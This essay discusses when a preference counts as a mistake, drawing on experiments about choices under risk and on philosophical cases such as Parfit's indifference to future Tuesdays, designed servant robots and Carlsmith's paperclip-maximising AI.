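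Arneson will never want to spend his days reading about science unless he takes the pill, so he neglects no future preference by refusing it. The woman of 25 who saved nothing for old age did neglect one, because if she lives to 70 she will want to heat her flat whether or not she has saved. The essay therefore proposes that we have reason to satisfy preferences, but not to create new ones just so that they can be satisfied.

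This explains, without appealing to a general rule about origins, why it is wrong to slip the pill into his coffee. Doing so goes against what he wants at the time. Once he has taken it, however, he does want to read, so he could make the same complaint about us if we then slipped him an antidote. He would have a claim against the person who drugged him, but someone choosing his birthday present should probably buy him a book.

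### Creatures who want to serve

A new mind created to want to serve has no earlier preferences to override. The philosopher Steve Petersen argues in *Designing People to Serve* (2012) that creating one could be permissible even if it were a full person. He imagines robots that love doing laundry. Unlike enslaved people, they would not be kept from doing what they want, and unlike victims of brainwashing, they would not have had earlier desires replaced. An engineer would have chosen their desires, but humans don't choose their own either, and Petersen sees no reason why desires that come from evolution and upbringing should be more authentic.

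Eric Schwitzgebel and Mara Garza disagree with him about what a designer may do. In *Designing AI with Rights, Consciousness, Self-Respect, and Freedom* (2020), they imagine an artificial person designed to want to die on a scientific mission into the sun, and to go with great pleasure. They think there is something wrong with making a person who gives up its life so readily. They argue that if a creature's interests matter as much as a human's, its designers should give it an appropriate sense of its own worth, along with the freedom to explore other values and perhaps to reject the ones it started with.

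Petersen can answer part of this. A laundry robot could know that it matters as much as its owner and still love laundry, just as a nurse can enjoy looking after people without thinking she matters less than they do. It could also be free to try other work and return to laundry. Such a robot would meet Schwitzgebel and Garza's requirements, and its strange beginning would be no reason to discount its preference. If its makers had built it unable to consider any other life, its love of laundry would be much weaker evidence that laundry was good for it.

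Even then, the makers would be mainly at fault. A robot that can't want anything else gains nothing when an observer hides the laundry to protect its freedom. It might benefit from being able to consider other lives, but giving it that ability without its agreement would look rather like slipping Arneson the pill.

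## Experiments that ask whether a choice was a mistake

Leonard Savage changed one of his answers to Allais's gambles and felt that he had corrected an error. Some economists have based a test on his experience. Under this test, a choice is a mistake if the person would change it after seeing that it conflicts with a principle they accept.

In this test, the observer only has to point out the conflict, and the person decides which side of it to give up. When Joe meant to stay healthy but took the cake, an observer needed general knowledge about health to decide whether to correct his intention or his choice. People with very unusual values can pass the test, because the principles concern only how choices fit together.

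### Three principles

Most of the experiments use principles from the standard theory of rational choice, such as these:

- **Transitivity.** If you choose tea over coffee and coffee over cocoa, you should choose tea over cocoa.
- **Independence of irrelevant alternatives.** If you order the fish when the menu offers fish, steak and pasta, you should still order the fish when the pasta has run out and only the steak is left.
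- **Independence.** If you would rather have a bicycle than a tent, you should rather have a 10% chance of the bicycle than a 10% chance of the tent. More exactly, if you prefer *p* to *q*, then for any third prospect *r* and any probability λ above zero, you should prefer λ*p* + (1 − λ)*r* to λ*q* + (1 − λ)*r*. In the example, *r* is winning nothing and λ is 0.1.

Independence seems obvious when the prizes are bicycles and tents. It is less obvious when one option is certain, because mixing in a chance of winning nothing removes that certainty. Allais's gambles are built on this difference. Savage relied on the closely related sure-thing principle, under which tickets that pay the same amount whichever gamble you choose should not affect your choice.

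Allais didn't think people who broke the principle were confused. Mongin (2019) points out in *The Allais paradox* that Allais offered his puzzle as an argument about "the rational man", not "the real man". Allais and Savage disagreed about what a careful person would choose, so asking careful people seems a sensible way to make progress.

### Arguing with people about their choices

In 1974, Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky gave people arguments for and against the sure-thing principle and found that many still broke it. But the experiment had only 29 participants and no real money was at stake, as Herweg, Hippel and colleagues (2026) note in *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk*.

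Humphrey and Kruse have since repeated the experiment with real payments and many more people, and violations again persisted after people read the arguments. In an earlier version of their paper, Herweg, Hippel and colleagues (2024) report that violations followed a systematic pattern after people had read the arguments, but not before. If the violations were careless slips, we would expect reading the arguments to make them rarer or leave them scattered.

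This is fairly good evidence that some people reject the sure-thing principle on reflection. It isn't conclusive, because someone may stick to a choice without understanding the argument against it, or give in to an argument mainly because the experimenter seems to want them to.

### Choosing the principle first

Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, found a way to confront people with their own views instead of an experimenter's argument. Their laboratory experiment had three stages:

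1. Participants looked at a series of rules, illustrated with coloured circles, and decided whether they wanted each rule to make a choice for them. If someone picked transitivity and then chose A over B and B over C, the rule could choose A over C on their behalf, and they might be paid accordingly.
2. They chose between lotteries that gave them opportunities to break the rules.
3. They saw each conflict between a rule they had picked and the lotteries they had chosen. They could change their lottery choices, give up the rule, do some of both, or leave the conflict alone.

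The rules included six standard principles and the opposite of each one. Under the opposite of transitivity, for example, someone who chose A over B and B over C would get C rather than A. Participants wanted the standard principles about 85% of the time and the opposites about 10% of the time, so they weren't simply agreeing to whatever the experimenters showed them.

But people who had picked a principle broke it about as often as people who hadn't. When they saw the conflict, they changed their lottery choices to fit the principle in 47% of cases and gave up the principle in 13%. Nielsen and Rehbeck interpret the violations in the 47% as mistakes by the participants' own standards, but they warn against concluding that violations of these principles are mistakes in general.

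In just over a third of cases, participants kept both the principle and the choice that broke it. Some of them may have thought the principle was a good guide with exceptions, which could be a considered view. Others may not have understood the conflict or may not have wanted to spend more time on it. We can't tell from the test which of these people made a mistake.

The 47% may also be too high. Herweg and colleagues report an objection from Benjamin and colleagues, who think that showing people a plausible rule in the abstract is itself an argument for following it. The participants were given no argument for breaking it. A person might accept independence when it is shown as a row of coloured circles, before realising that it requires them to ignore the difference between a certain prize and a likely one.

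### Different principles, different results

Combining six principles into one figure can hide differences between them. *Reconsidering mistakes* (Bayle, Dubois and Varaine, 2026) reanalysed the original data one principle at a time. It compared how often people changed a lottery choice to fit a standard principle with how often they changed one to fit its opposite. This comparison matters because some people will change an answer just because they are asked about it again.

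Across all six principles combined, people were more likely to revise their choices to fit the standard version. But when Bayle and colleagues looked at each principle separately, they found a reliable difference only for transitivity and independence of irrelevant alternatives. Nielsen and Rehbeck had also found no difference for independence in their own earlier online experiment. Participants changed 31% of conflicting choices to fit independence and 31% to fit its opposite.

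Bayle and colleagues then ran a new online experiment on irrelevant alternatives with 451 people, of whom 78% picked the standard principle and 51% picked its opposite. Participants who picked the standard principle and then broke it corrected an average of 21% of their violations, compared with 7% for those who picked and then broke the opposite.

So the original result held up for this principle, but was much weaker than in the laboratory. The 78% and 51% add up to 129%, so at least 29% of participants must have asked for both a rule and its opposite. They can't all have understood what they were asking for. Even people who wanted the standard principle left most of their violations uncorrected.

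Bayle and colleagues give two explanations of why people rarely correct violations of independence. One is that people reject the principle, as Slovic and Tversky's participants seemed to. The other is that independence is complicated, since it involves lotteries mixed with other lotteries, and people can't see that they have violated it even when someone shows them. The revision rates fit both explanations, but an observer should respect the choice in the first case and not necessarily in the second.

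The lotteries themselves may also explain some of the differences. In two of the three sets of lotteries that tested transitivity, one option was clearly better than the others, so anyone who violated transitivity had probably made a mistake and could easily see it. A person with a real reason to be intransitive would have had little chance to show it.

### Breaking a principle on purpose

Herweg and colleagues deliberately used lotteries that people might have a reason to get "wrong". In this example, the same random number determines what both lotteries would pay:

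| Chance | Lottery 1 pays | Lottery 2 pays |
|---|---|---|
| 18% | €0 | €9 |
| 20% | €30 | €9 |
| 42% | €9 | €0 |
| 20% | €0 | €30 |

Both lotteries give a 20% chance of €30, but the first gives a 42% chance of €9 and the second only 38%. The first is therefore better according to the principle of stochastic dominance, under which people should choose one lottery over another if it gives them at least as good a chance of reaching every amount of money and a better chance of reaching some amount.

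Suppose a woman hates learning that she missed a large prize. If she takes Lottery 1, she has one chance in five of winning nothing and learning that she would have won €30 with Lottery 2. If she takes Lottery 2, the most she can miss is €21. She might knowingly accept a slightly smaller chance of €9 to avoid the worst regret. When Loomes and colleagues offered a version of this choice with smaller prizes, 42% of 90 people took the second lottery.

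Herweg and colleagues made several changes to Nielsen and Rehbeck's design. They left out the opposite rules, whose presence may have made the standard ones look better by comparison. They also let everyone reconsider all their choices, including people who had never wanted the principle in question. They counted a violation as a mistake if the person changed the lottery choices to fit the principle and ended up wanting the principle, and as intentional if the person kept breaking the principle and ended up not wanting it.

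For any one principle, about 60% of participants followed the standard theory, and about 25% broke the principle in a way the researchers could classify. Roughly 70% of these violations were intentional and 30% were mistakes. Intentional violations outnumbered mistakes for transitivity and two other principles, but not for stochastic dominance.

The researchers could clearly classify about half the participants individually. Of these, 24% never broke a principle, 24% broke one only by mistake and 52% broke at least one on purpose. That 52% is about a quarter of everyone in the experiment, so we can't conclude from it that most people reject the standard principles.

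Some of the "intentional" violations may not have been very thoughtful either. A participant who broke a principle they had never asked for, then clicked through the revision stage without reading, would count as breaking it on purpose. But definitions alone don't explain the contrast with the earlier experiment, because Herweg and colleagues' conclusions still held when they applied Nielsen and Rehbeck's method of analysis to their own data.

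The share of violations that are mistakes probably depends on the principle, the lotteries and whether people have a reason to break the rule. When someone breaks independence, an observer learns that two of that person's choices conflict with a well-known theory, but still has to ask what the person thinks of the theory to find out whether either choice was a mistake.

### Three ways a choice can go wrong

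A person can also make a mistake without breaking any of these principles. Someone who consistently buys the wrong medicine because she misread the label still makes transitive choices. In *When Are Decisions Improvable?*, Bernheim, Lucia and colleagues (2026), including Nielsen, propose a broader framework that covers such cases by examining where in the process a choice went wrong.

They call a choice *improvable* if someone who had the same information, knew everything the chooser cared about and could always find the best option would have chosen differently. They prefer this word to "mistake" because a shortcut can be sensible and still give a worse result. If comparing forty brands of rice would take an hour, picking the second-best brand in ten seconds is improvable but hardly a mistake.

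Suppose a person chooses an action *x* from a set of options *X*. Given the available information *I*, the action leads to various consequences *y* with probabilities described by *F*(*y* | *x*, *I*). A function *u* scores these prospects according to what the person really cares about. The best choice is the *x* in *X* that gives the highest value of *u*(*F*(· | *x*, *I*)), and a person can fail to reach it in three ways:

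- **Characterisation failure.** This is the kind of misunderstanding that Bernheim's definition of a mistake already covered. The person acts as if the options were *Z* instead of *X*, or the probabilities were *G* instead of *F*. A woman rents a flat because she thinks it is ten minutes from her office, when it is actually forty.
- **Judgement failure.** The person scores the consequences with some other function, *v*, instead of *u*. The woman knows about the forty-minute journey but gives it less weight than her own true values would.
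- **Optimisation failure.** The person understands the options and has the right criteria but doesn't find or choose the best option. The woman gets tired of looking and never compares the last two flats on her list.

### Can anyone prove a failure of judgement?

Bernheim and colleagues can define a judgement failure precisely, but they doubt that evidence could ever prove one. They discuss the claim that people drink too many sugary drinks because they give their health too little weight. Suppose a health official makes this claim about a man who drinks cola every day. The official might show that:

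- he cares about his health but never thinks about it when he buys cola;
- he has false beliefs about the health risks of sugar; or
- he knows the risks but doesn't understand how they could affect the length and quality of his life.

Any of these would be a good reason to doubt his choice, but they are all characterisation failures. He may already know everything the official could tell him and still think the cola is worth it.

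The official could point out that the man sometimes says he ought to care more about his health, but like Joe's regret at the mirror, this shows only that he is conflicted.

Another difficulty is that *v* can differ from *u* only if the person has a true set of values they are failing to use. Infante and colleagues would say that this brings back the inner rational agent. In practice, Bernheim and colleagues avoid most of this difficulty by looking only for the other two kinds of failure.

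None of this proves that the cola drinker's judgement is good. Someone who believes in independent facts about value can still claim that no drink is worth ten years of life, but they will need to support that claim with an argument about what matters, because an experiment can't. Similarly, if Ord understood both the day of torture and the ten years, and took the option he ranked higher, none of these methods could show that he had ranked them wrongly.

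### Why false alarms are worse than misses

A test for mistakes can fail by missing a real mistake or by flagging a sound choice. Bernheim and colleagues think that flagging a sound choice is the more serious error because of how economists use the results. To work out what is good for someone, an economist starts with all of that person's choices, discards the ones that a test has flagged, and treats the rest as showing what the person values. Another test may catch a mistake that the first one missed, but further tests won't restore a sound choice that has been discarded, so the economist loses real evidence of what the person wants.

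Using more tests also produces more false alarms. Suppose an economist discards any choice flagged by at least one of three independent tests, and each test wrongly flags 10% of sound choices. Only 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 72.9% of sound choices will pass all three, so the economist will discard about 27% of them.

Bernheim and colleagues also appeal to a principle of classical liberalism, that a government needs strong evidence before it overrules a choice that someone made freely. This is persuasive when the government is considering a ban. But failing to notice a mistake can also be terrible. If a patient refuses a transfusion because she misheard the doctor, and nobody notices, she may die from a misunderstanding. It makes sense for the doctor to use a sensitive test for such mistakes, provided that a positive result leads only to another conversation. A false alarm then takes a few minutes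 of her time, but it does much more harm if the doctor gives her blood against her will.

### Three tests of the same choices

Bernheim and colleagues compared three methods for detecting improvable choices, in experiments with more than 4,000 people and 74,000 decisions. About half the decisions involved small lotteries, and the rest were similar-looking tasks without risk. In a typical lottery task, a person chose between $25 for sure and an 80% chance of $30. In a related task, the choice was between a 20% chance of $25 and a 16% chance of $30. The second pair is the first pair with an 80% chance of winning nothing mixed into both options, so independence requires the same choice in both tasks.

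The researchers studied two well-known patterns. People tend to be cautious even when little money is at stake, and they are less cautious when both options are risky. The second pattern is called the common ratio effect. In the main experiment, the sure amount was $1 more than the lottery's average payment in half the tasks and $1 less in the other half. Someone who cared only about average payments would have taken the sure amount half the time, but participants took it about three-quarters of the time.

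To find out whether this caution was a mistake, the researchers used these methods:

- **Checking understanding.** Participants filled in a table showing the possible payments and how likely each one was. They got 11% of the tables wrong. They chose the sure amount 75% of the time when the table was right and 67% when it was wrong, so misunderstanding doesn't explain the caution.
- **Asking for confidence.** Participants rated their confidence in each choice from 0 to 100. When they gave a rating below 50, they chose the safe option 43% of the time, compared with 78% for their other choices. If low confidence is a sign of a mistake, the mistake was taking the risk.
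- **Comparing with riskless tasks.** Participants faced similar-looking choices in which every ticket in a bag paid the same, so "80% of $30" meant exactly $24. They still chose the supposedly safe option 64% of the time, although it was the better one in only half the tasks. If this error has the same cause as the caution in real lotteries, being cautious was the mistake.

An adviser who trusted the confidence ratings would therefore steer people towards safe options, while one who trusted the comparison with riskless tasks would steer the same people away from them.

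Checking whether participants understood the task gave the most reliable warnings of mistakes, but it missed many of them. Bernheim and colleagues could count the misses in the riskless tasks because those tasks have right answers. Participants chose the larger payment 97% of the time when they filled in the table correctly, compared with 65% when they got it wrong. But they had filled in the table correctly for about a quarter of all the wrong choices. Lotteries probably give people who pass a test of understanding more ways to choose badly than a choice between two fixed sums does.

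### What low confidence means

Someone who says they aren't confident in a choice may suspect that they chose badly, or they may just be unsure how it will turn out. For example, a person who buys a lottery ticket can be quite sure that she wants it without being at all sure that it will win.

Bernheim and colleagues asked 600 people to explain their doubts. The researchers described eight possible reasons for low confidence, gave an everyday example of each and checked that participants could tell the reasons apart. Some suggested a mistake, such as not understanding the options or relying on a rough shortcut. Others didn't, such as being nearly indifferent, having no single right way to weigh the options or knowing that the chosen lottery might not pay.

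For lotteries, reasons that suggested a mistake got top ratings in only 22% of cases, compared with 52% for riskless tasks, so the same number on the scale can mean different things in different settings. In half of the lottery cases, a top reason was just that the chosen option was risky, which explains why confidence was higher for safe choices.

Another experiment asked 349 people more precisely how certain they were that the option they picked was actually their best decision, given their preferences and the information they had. The result was similar, although reasons that suggested a mistake now ranked highest for 38% of risky choices. This is a reason for some care with the evidence that hyperbolic discounting comes from complexity, which relies partly, but not only, on people's uncertainty about their answers. However, Bernheim and colleagues didn't test choices about delayed payments.

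A simple remedy is to ask people why they are unsure. If they say they didn't understand the options, an observer has good reason to set the choice aside. If they say they are torn between two things they care about, they have described a hard choice and may not have made a mistake.

### Lotteries without the risk

Comparing lotteries with riskless tasks is controversial largely because of Oprea's *Decisions Under Risk are Decisions Under Complexity* (2024). He showed people sets of 100 boxes, for example 90 containing $25 and 10 containing nothing. In the lottery version, the computer would open one box at random and pay its contents. In the riskless version, a mirror like those in his work with Enke and Graeber on delayed payments, it would pay the average of all 100 boxes, which is exactly $22.50 in this example.

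People tend to pay more for a small chance of a prize than it pays out on average, and less for a large chance. With losses, the pattern reverses. People also tend to give losses more weight than gains of the same size. Prospect theory, the best-known theory of how people actually choose under risk, includes these patterns, and many economists have taken them to show what people want.

Oprea tested 673 people and found that the same patterns appeared in the mirrors about as strongly as in the lotteries. Valuing the $22.50 mirror at $19 loses money, whatever someone thinks of risk. People who showed the patterns more strongly in mirrors also tended to show them more strongly in lotteries. Oprea concluded that the patterns come largely from the difficulty of working out what the boxes are worth, and that policymakers shouldn't treat them as preferences.

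Banki, Simonsohn and colleagues (2025) replied in *Decisions Under Risk Are Decisions Under Complexity: Comment* that Oprea's participants were confused. Three-quarters of them had made errors on comprehension questions about the instructions, and these participants accounted for the similarity in how people valued lotteries and mirrors. If people thought the mirrors were lotteries, they would value them like lotteries. That mistake about the mirrors would not show whether their attitude to real lotteries was mistaken.

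According to Bernheim and colleagues, Oprea defends his interpretation by arguing that inattentive people both fail the questions and take shortcuts in every task, and that participants' answers improved as they received corrections. In *Reply to Data Colada*, Oprea also denies that he rejected prospect theory, which he regards as a description of behaviour that leaves its causes open. He objects that a small change in the data could overturn the critics' results about the median answer. Simonsohn (2025), in *“Complexity” 2*, defends the use of medians.

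Bernheim and colleagues tested the confusion explanation by repeating the comparison in Oprea's format with 1,200 people. Half of the participants saw a prominent reminder that the mirrors involved no risk. These are the results for the first set of tasks each person completed:

| Participants | "Safe" choices in mirrors (50% is correct) | Safe choices in lotteries |
|---|---|---|
| No reminder | 60% | 78% |
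| Reminder | 53% | 76% |
| Some errors on the comprehension questions | 58% | 75% |
| No errors on the comprehension questions | 49% | 81% |

The reminder nearly removed the false caution in mirrors but hardly affected the caution in lotteries. People who understood the instructions perfectly showed no false caution and were, if anything, more cautious about real risks. These results are hard to reconcile with the idea that inattentive people take the same shortcuts in both kinds of task, although Oprea's own data show somewhat stronger patterns in lotteries among people who failed the questions.

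Complexity still caused many errors. Even with the reminder, people chose the smaller payment in 27% of the mirror tasks, but these errors no longer resembled caution. Some people also seemed to distrust their own arithmetic. In another experiment, people chose between two riskless options. When the second was worth more, they chose it 93% of the time if only the first required a calculation, but 84% of the time if only the second did.

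So the evidence from mirrors doesn't show whether caution in real lotteries is a mistake or a considered preference. Even people who understood every lottery could have been following a habit that they would give up if someone questioned it. But Humphrey and Kruse questioned a related habit, and many of their participants kept it. A doctor would need better evidence of error than these experiments have produced before "correcting" how patients weigh certainty.

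## Consistent agents with strange values

Someone who understands their options, breaks no principle they accept and stands by the choice afterwards passes every test for mistakes. If Ord were like this, Tomasik could still think a day of torture too much to accept in exchange, but he would have to explain what was wrong with an informed, consistent, stable and endorsed preference. Philosophers have invented people with much stranger preferences than Ord's to find out whether a preference that passes these tests can still be criticized.

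David Hume argued that a desire can't be false because it doesn't represent how things are. He therefore saw nothing contrary to reason in preferring the destruction of the whole world to a scratched finger. In *Rationality and Time*, Parfit (1984) quotes Hume's less dramatic remark that preferring what one admits is one's own lesser good is no more contrary to reason than this.

Hume wasn't recommending either preference. We could call the man who prefers the destruction of the world to a scratched finger a monster and still agree that he had reasoned correctly. But his finger presumably wouldn't survive the end of the world, so to make him consistent we have to imagine that he minds scratches in particular and doesn't mind dying.

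Parfit thought this view gave reason too small a role. If no desire is irrational, and it is rational to do whatever one thinks will best fulfil one's present desires, then "it could be rational to do anything", as he wrote in *Reasons and Persons* (1984).

Parfit didn't think it was always irrational to choose what is worse for oneself. *Parfit's Ethics*, by the philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell, retells his example of someone who chooses a painful death to save several other people. This person is thinking clearly and knows that they could let the others die and live well, without remorse. Few of us would call the choice irrational, so a strange preference isn't irrational just because it is bad for the person who has it. To show that a preference was irrational, Parfit needed an example in which it also did no good in any other way.

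### Indifference to future Tuesdays

Parfit imagined a man who cares a great deal about how pleasant or painful his future will be, and cares equally about every part of it except Tuesdays. On a Tuesday, he minds pain as much as anyone. But he never cares about pain on a future Tuesday, so he would choose a very painful operation next Tuesday over a much milder one next Wednesday. He knows which operation will hurt more, that he is the one who will suffer, and that "Tuesday" is only a name on a calendar.

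It matters that he knows all this. If he had a false belief about the operations, he might be mistaken without being irrational, like the drinker who was served petrol instead of gin.

The argument that he is irrational goes roughly as follows:

1. The operation on Tuesday will hurt more than the one on Wednesday and is no better in any other way.
2. The fact that a pain will come on a Tuesday is no reason to prefer it.
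3. So he prefers the worse of two pains for no reason.
4. It is irrational to prefer the worse of two pains for no reason.
5. Therefore his preference is irrational.

A follower of Hume can accept the first premise and reject the second. If people's reasons come from what they care about, then the man has a reason to choose Tuesday, since he avoids a pain he cares about and suffers one he doesn't. Parfit would answer that not caring about agony can't make it unimportant. That is plausible, but a follower of Hume denies it, so the argument is unlikely to persuade anyone who doesn't already find the man's preference absurd.

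*Examples of Irrational Desires* (2007) offers a diagnosis that assumes less: the man fails to treat like cases alike. He thinks pain is worth avoiding on six days of the week but not on the seventh, even though it feels the same. Even a follower of Hume might accept a rule against arbitrary distinctions, because it concerns only how a person's preferences fit together.

But the man could obey this rule by no longer caring about future pain on *any* day. Chappell thinks that would only make his mistake bigger. If Chappell is right, inconsistency wasn't the man's only mistake, and his critics have to claim that agony is worth avoiding whether or not he wants to avoid it.

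They also have to say which cases are alike, and they can't work that out just by checking the man's preferences for consistency. Suppose they count two pains as alike if they feel the same, whenever they happen. Parfit pointed out, when discussing near bias, that a pain also feels the same whoever has it. Someone who relied on feeling alone would therefore have to condemn everyone who minds their own toothache more than a stranger's. Most people will reply that it matters who has the pain but not whether it comes on a Tuesday or a Wednesday. They are probably right, but their reply rests on a judgment about what matters.

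### Filling in his psychology

Parfit tells us what the man prefers and little else about him. The philosopher Sharon Street argued that he isn't so obviously irrational once we imagine him in detail ("In Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference", 2009). In "Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference" (2009), Chappell describes two versions of the man that Street considers and adds one of his own.

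In one of Street's versions, which is close to Parfit's own description, the man's attitude changes at midnight. On Monday he is content to have the painful operation the next day. On Tuesday he is horrified and tries to cancel it, and on Wednesday he is content again. It is almost as if a different person took over his body once a week, and the man of the other six days kept leaving that person the pain. We may then object mainly to how he treats whoever he is on Tuesdays, which is a moral complaint rather than one about his reasoning.

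Street's other version is a creature called Indy, who has the same attitude to Tuesday pain all week, including on Tuesday itself. Perhaps because of some bizarre evolutionary history, he feels detached from pain one day in seven, as a Buddhist monk might from the heat of burning coals. He notices the pain but stays calm. This happens whether or not he knows what day it is, so if someone locked him in a dungeon, he could work out that it was Tuesday by noticing that he had stopped minding pain. Indy is sensible to book his operations for Tuesdays, and he seems more like an alien than like a man who has made a mistake.

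Chappell objects that Indy isn't an example of indifference to Tuesdays. Pain on a Tuesday doesn't make Indy suffer as it would on a Wednesday, so he may just prefer to have pain when it bothers him least, as anyone would. To test whether it is irrational to disregard pain on Tuesdays *as such*, we need a man whose mind works the same way all week and whose preference depends on the thought that it is Tuesday. If he mistook a Tuesday for a Wednesday, pain would be as agonising for him as on any other day.

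Chappell then imagines a machine that can produce any experience, and offers a choice:

- On Tuesday, the machine causes intense suffering. It first convinces its user that it is Wednesday, if that is what it takes to stop him from detaching himself.
- On Wednesday, the machine causes moderate suffering.

Someone who truly doesn't care about future Tuesdays will choose the intense suffering. If Indy chooses the moderate suffering, he does care about suffering on Tuesdays and had never experienced any. If he chooses the intense suffering, he no longer seems reasonable, because he seemed so only while he didn't suffer much on Tuesdays. Chappell concludes that real indifference to future Tuesdays is as irrational as ever.

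He is right that Indy's good sense depended on his calm. But the machine case removes a distraction from Parfit's example while relying on the same intuition, so it doesn't prove that the man who chooses Tuesday has made an error.

The machine also raises a problem for observers who count only corrected preferences, the ones a person would have without false beliefs. While it is running, Chappell's man will beg for it to stop, believing that it is Wednesday. If he learned the truth, he might well tell us to carry on, and in that case these observers would have to ignore his screams. A subjectivist could reply, in the spirit of Sobel's work on informed preferences, that nobody understands the pain better than he does at that moment, so his plea should count for more than his indifference on Monday.

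### Caligula and the woman who would rather starve

Street calls agents like Indy *ideally coherent eccentrics*. They are consistent and fully informed, but their values strike almost everyone as bizarre. The philosopher Allan Gibbard described two other examples.

One is an ideally coherent Caligula. *Constructivism and the Problem of Normative Indeterminacy* describes him as judging that he has reason to torture people for fun, and traces him to Gibbard's 1999 paper on lectures by Christine Korsgaard. Korsgaard, who defends a Kantian view of where reasons come from, had argued that anyone who values anything must value their own humanity, and therefore other people's too. If her argument works, Caligula is inconsistent. Gibbard doubted that consistency could require this much, and many philosophers share his doubt.

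The other is an ideally coherent anorexic, who would rather starve to death than have a figure plump enough to keep her alive. She understands that she will die, nothing else she wants conflicts with starving, and she would still choose it no matter how much she reflected. Real patients with anorexia may be nothing like her.

The woman is the harder case, though Caligula is more shocking. We can condemn Caligula for what he does to other people without claiming that he reasons badly, as Philippa Foot did when she accused her amoral man of villainy but not of inconsistency. The woman isn't wronging anybody, so if something is wrong with her preference, it must be that starving is bad *for her*, even though it is what she most wants.

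### What subjectivists have to accept

Subjectivists think that a person's reasons come from their own desires or values, so they have to say that both of these characters have reason to do what they want. Street accepts a view of this kind, called constructivism. She thinks facts about what people have reason to do consist in what follows from their own judgments about reasons. These judgments can commit them to things they haven't noticed. If someone judges that she must get to Rome immediately, she has a reason to take a plane, even if she hasn't realised that flying is the only way to get there in time.

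Constructivism explains why people's reasons tend to motivate them, and it doesn't require any facts about value independent of anyone's valuing things. But it seems to imply that some people have too many reasons and others too few. On this view, Caligula has a reason to torture people, and someone who sees no reason to save a drowning child, even if he would lose nothing by it, may not have one.

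Street's view would give Caligula clear reasons for his cruelty, and it also has a less obvious problem with people who aren't coherent. *Constructivism and the Problem of Normative Indeterminacy* gives the example of a customer in a café who judges both that she ought to have the soup instead of the salad and that she ought to have the salad instead of the soup. On Street's view, judgments that conflict this directly aren't genuine judgments, so neither gives her a reason. It then seems to follow that she has no reason to choose either dish, though both are tasty, filling and cheap.

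Parfit's main objection to subjectivism is about agony. He thinks that everyone has a reason to want to avoid future agony, whatever they happen to care about now. Subjectivism seems to imply that a person who doesn't care about it has no such reason. (This concerns agony that is bad through and through. A masochist who gets pleasure from some pains can weigh the pleasure against the pain.)

Chappell reports a reply by Sobel, who suggests subjectivists can hold that if you will have a reason to get something later, you already have a reason to help bring it about. On this view, the man who changes at midnight has a reason on Monday to choose the milder operation, because on Tuesday he will desperately want the pain to stop.

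Chappell replies that Sobel's principle gives the man a reason to *act* so as to avoid the pain, but no reason to *want* to avoid it. Chappell also points out that the principle works the same way whatever the later desire is for. If the man were going to want agony on Tuesday, without enjoying it, he would now have just as good a reason to arrange some. Subjectivists who find that absurd must explain why a desire to escape agony is better than a desire to undergo it, which is hard to do without claiming that agony is bad. The principle also gives the woman who would rather starve no reason to eat, since she will never want anything else more.

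### What objectivists have to accept

Objectivists hold that some things are worth wanting and others aren't, however coherent the person who wants them. Chappell compares failing to care about agony with failing to fit one's beliefs to the evidence. On this view, the man who ignores Tuesdays, the woman who would rather starve and the pig that wants torture are all mistaken.

Objectivists can explain why people usually have reason to get what they want. Satisfying a desire often makes someone happy, and most people tend to want things that are good anyway, such as friendship and success in their main projects. Chappell suggests looking at cases where satisfying a desire brings neither happiness nor any other plausible good. He thinks it is much harder in those cases to believe that the desire alone gives someone a reason to satisfy it.

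But objectivists have to explain how anything could matter independently of what anyone cares about, and how people could find out that it did. Chappell says that calming people's doubts about the first remains a major challenge. The second is more pressing for anyone who has to judge an unusual preference in practice. An observer's list of good things may leave out something that is good for an unusual person. That person's happiness might reveal the omission, but if the missing good has nothing to do with happiness, the person can only insist that it matters, and the observer will be inclined to treat this as one more mistake.

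### Whether reflection would make everyone agree

Some philosophers hope to avoid this choice because they expect agents who know enough and reflect well enough to end up wanting the same things. Michael Smith defended a view like this in *The Moral Problem* (1994). If Smith is right, Caligula would lose his taste for torture if he knew enough and reflected well enough, and we could call his preference a mistake by standards he would come to accept.

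*On the limits of idealized values* points out that a subjectivist can accept this kind of agreement as long as the agents' attitudes explain why things are valuable. Agony would then be bad because every ideal agent would hate it. An objectivist would say instead that they would all hate it because it is bad.

Nobody has shown that reflection would make people's values converge, and philosophers still disagree about a great deal. Someone who believes in convergence can say that Caligula hasn't reflected enough, but they need to point to something he has overlooked. Otherwise the claim resembles Harsanyi's requirement of a suitable state of mind, which an observer can always accuse an unusual person of failing.

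Objectivists don't need to make this prediction. They can think that ignoring Tuesdays is a mistake and also that a brilliant, well-informed creature might go on ignoring them forever. Evidence that intelligent beings keep their odd values would therefore count against convergence but not against objectivism.

### Whether others should give the preference weight

An observer also has to decide whether to help someone get what they want, and calling the person irrational doesn't settle that. Suppose a patient can have a painful operation on Tuesday or a less painful one on Wednesday, and asks his surgeon for Tuesday. If he is like Indy, she should agree, because Indy won't suffer. If he is the man who changes at midnight, she has good reason to refuse, because on Tuesday he will be desperate to get off the table. She can reach both conclusions without deciding whether either patient is irrational.

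Tomasik starts from the idea that nothing mattered until there was someone to care about it. He imagines a universe containing only Chris, whose single aim is to build domino towers, and thinks there is a sense in which building them is right in that universe. He then adds Dorothy, whose single aim is to prevent domino towers and who cares about this twice as much as Chris cares about building them. Tomasik concludes that her preference should count twice as much as Chris's, so it would be best if nobody built any towers. He reaches this conclusion without asking whether dominoes are worth caring about.

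Tomasik applies the same reasoning to aliens whose overriding goal is to compute as many digits of pi as possible. A preference utilitarian would want these aliens to succeed, at least to some degree. To anyone who finds this preposterous, he replies that we would care about the digits too if we were the aliens, and that some human values seem no less absurd to him.

Tomasik weighs a preference by what kind of mind has it and how strongly, not by how sensible it is. He might give a tiny weight even to a thermostat's "preference" for 22.5 °C, but he would rather frustrate ten million such preferences than leave one mouse shivering for thirty seconds.

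The philosopher Joe Carlsmith is less willing to accept this fully. He discusses Clippy, an imaginary AI system that wants the world to contain as many paperclips as possible. He assumes for the sake of argument that no objective facts about value make Clippy wrong, and that Clippy would still want paperclips after ideal reflection.

One reason to help Clippy on its own terms is that we would want others to do the same for us. Carlsmith says that if someone could either send him on a luxury cruise or make a future utopia 5% more likely, he would ask for the better chance of utopia, even though he would never see it. He would be angry if they sent him on the cruise for his own good. Giving Clippy pleasure when it would rather have paperclips is a similar mistake, and saying that pleasure is objectively better doesn't excuse it.

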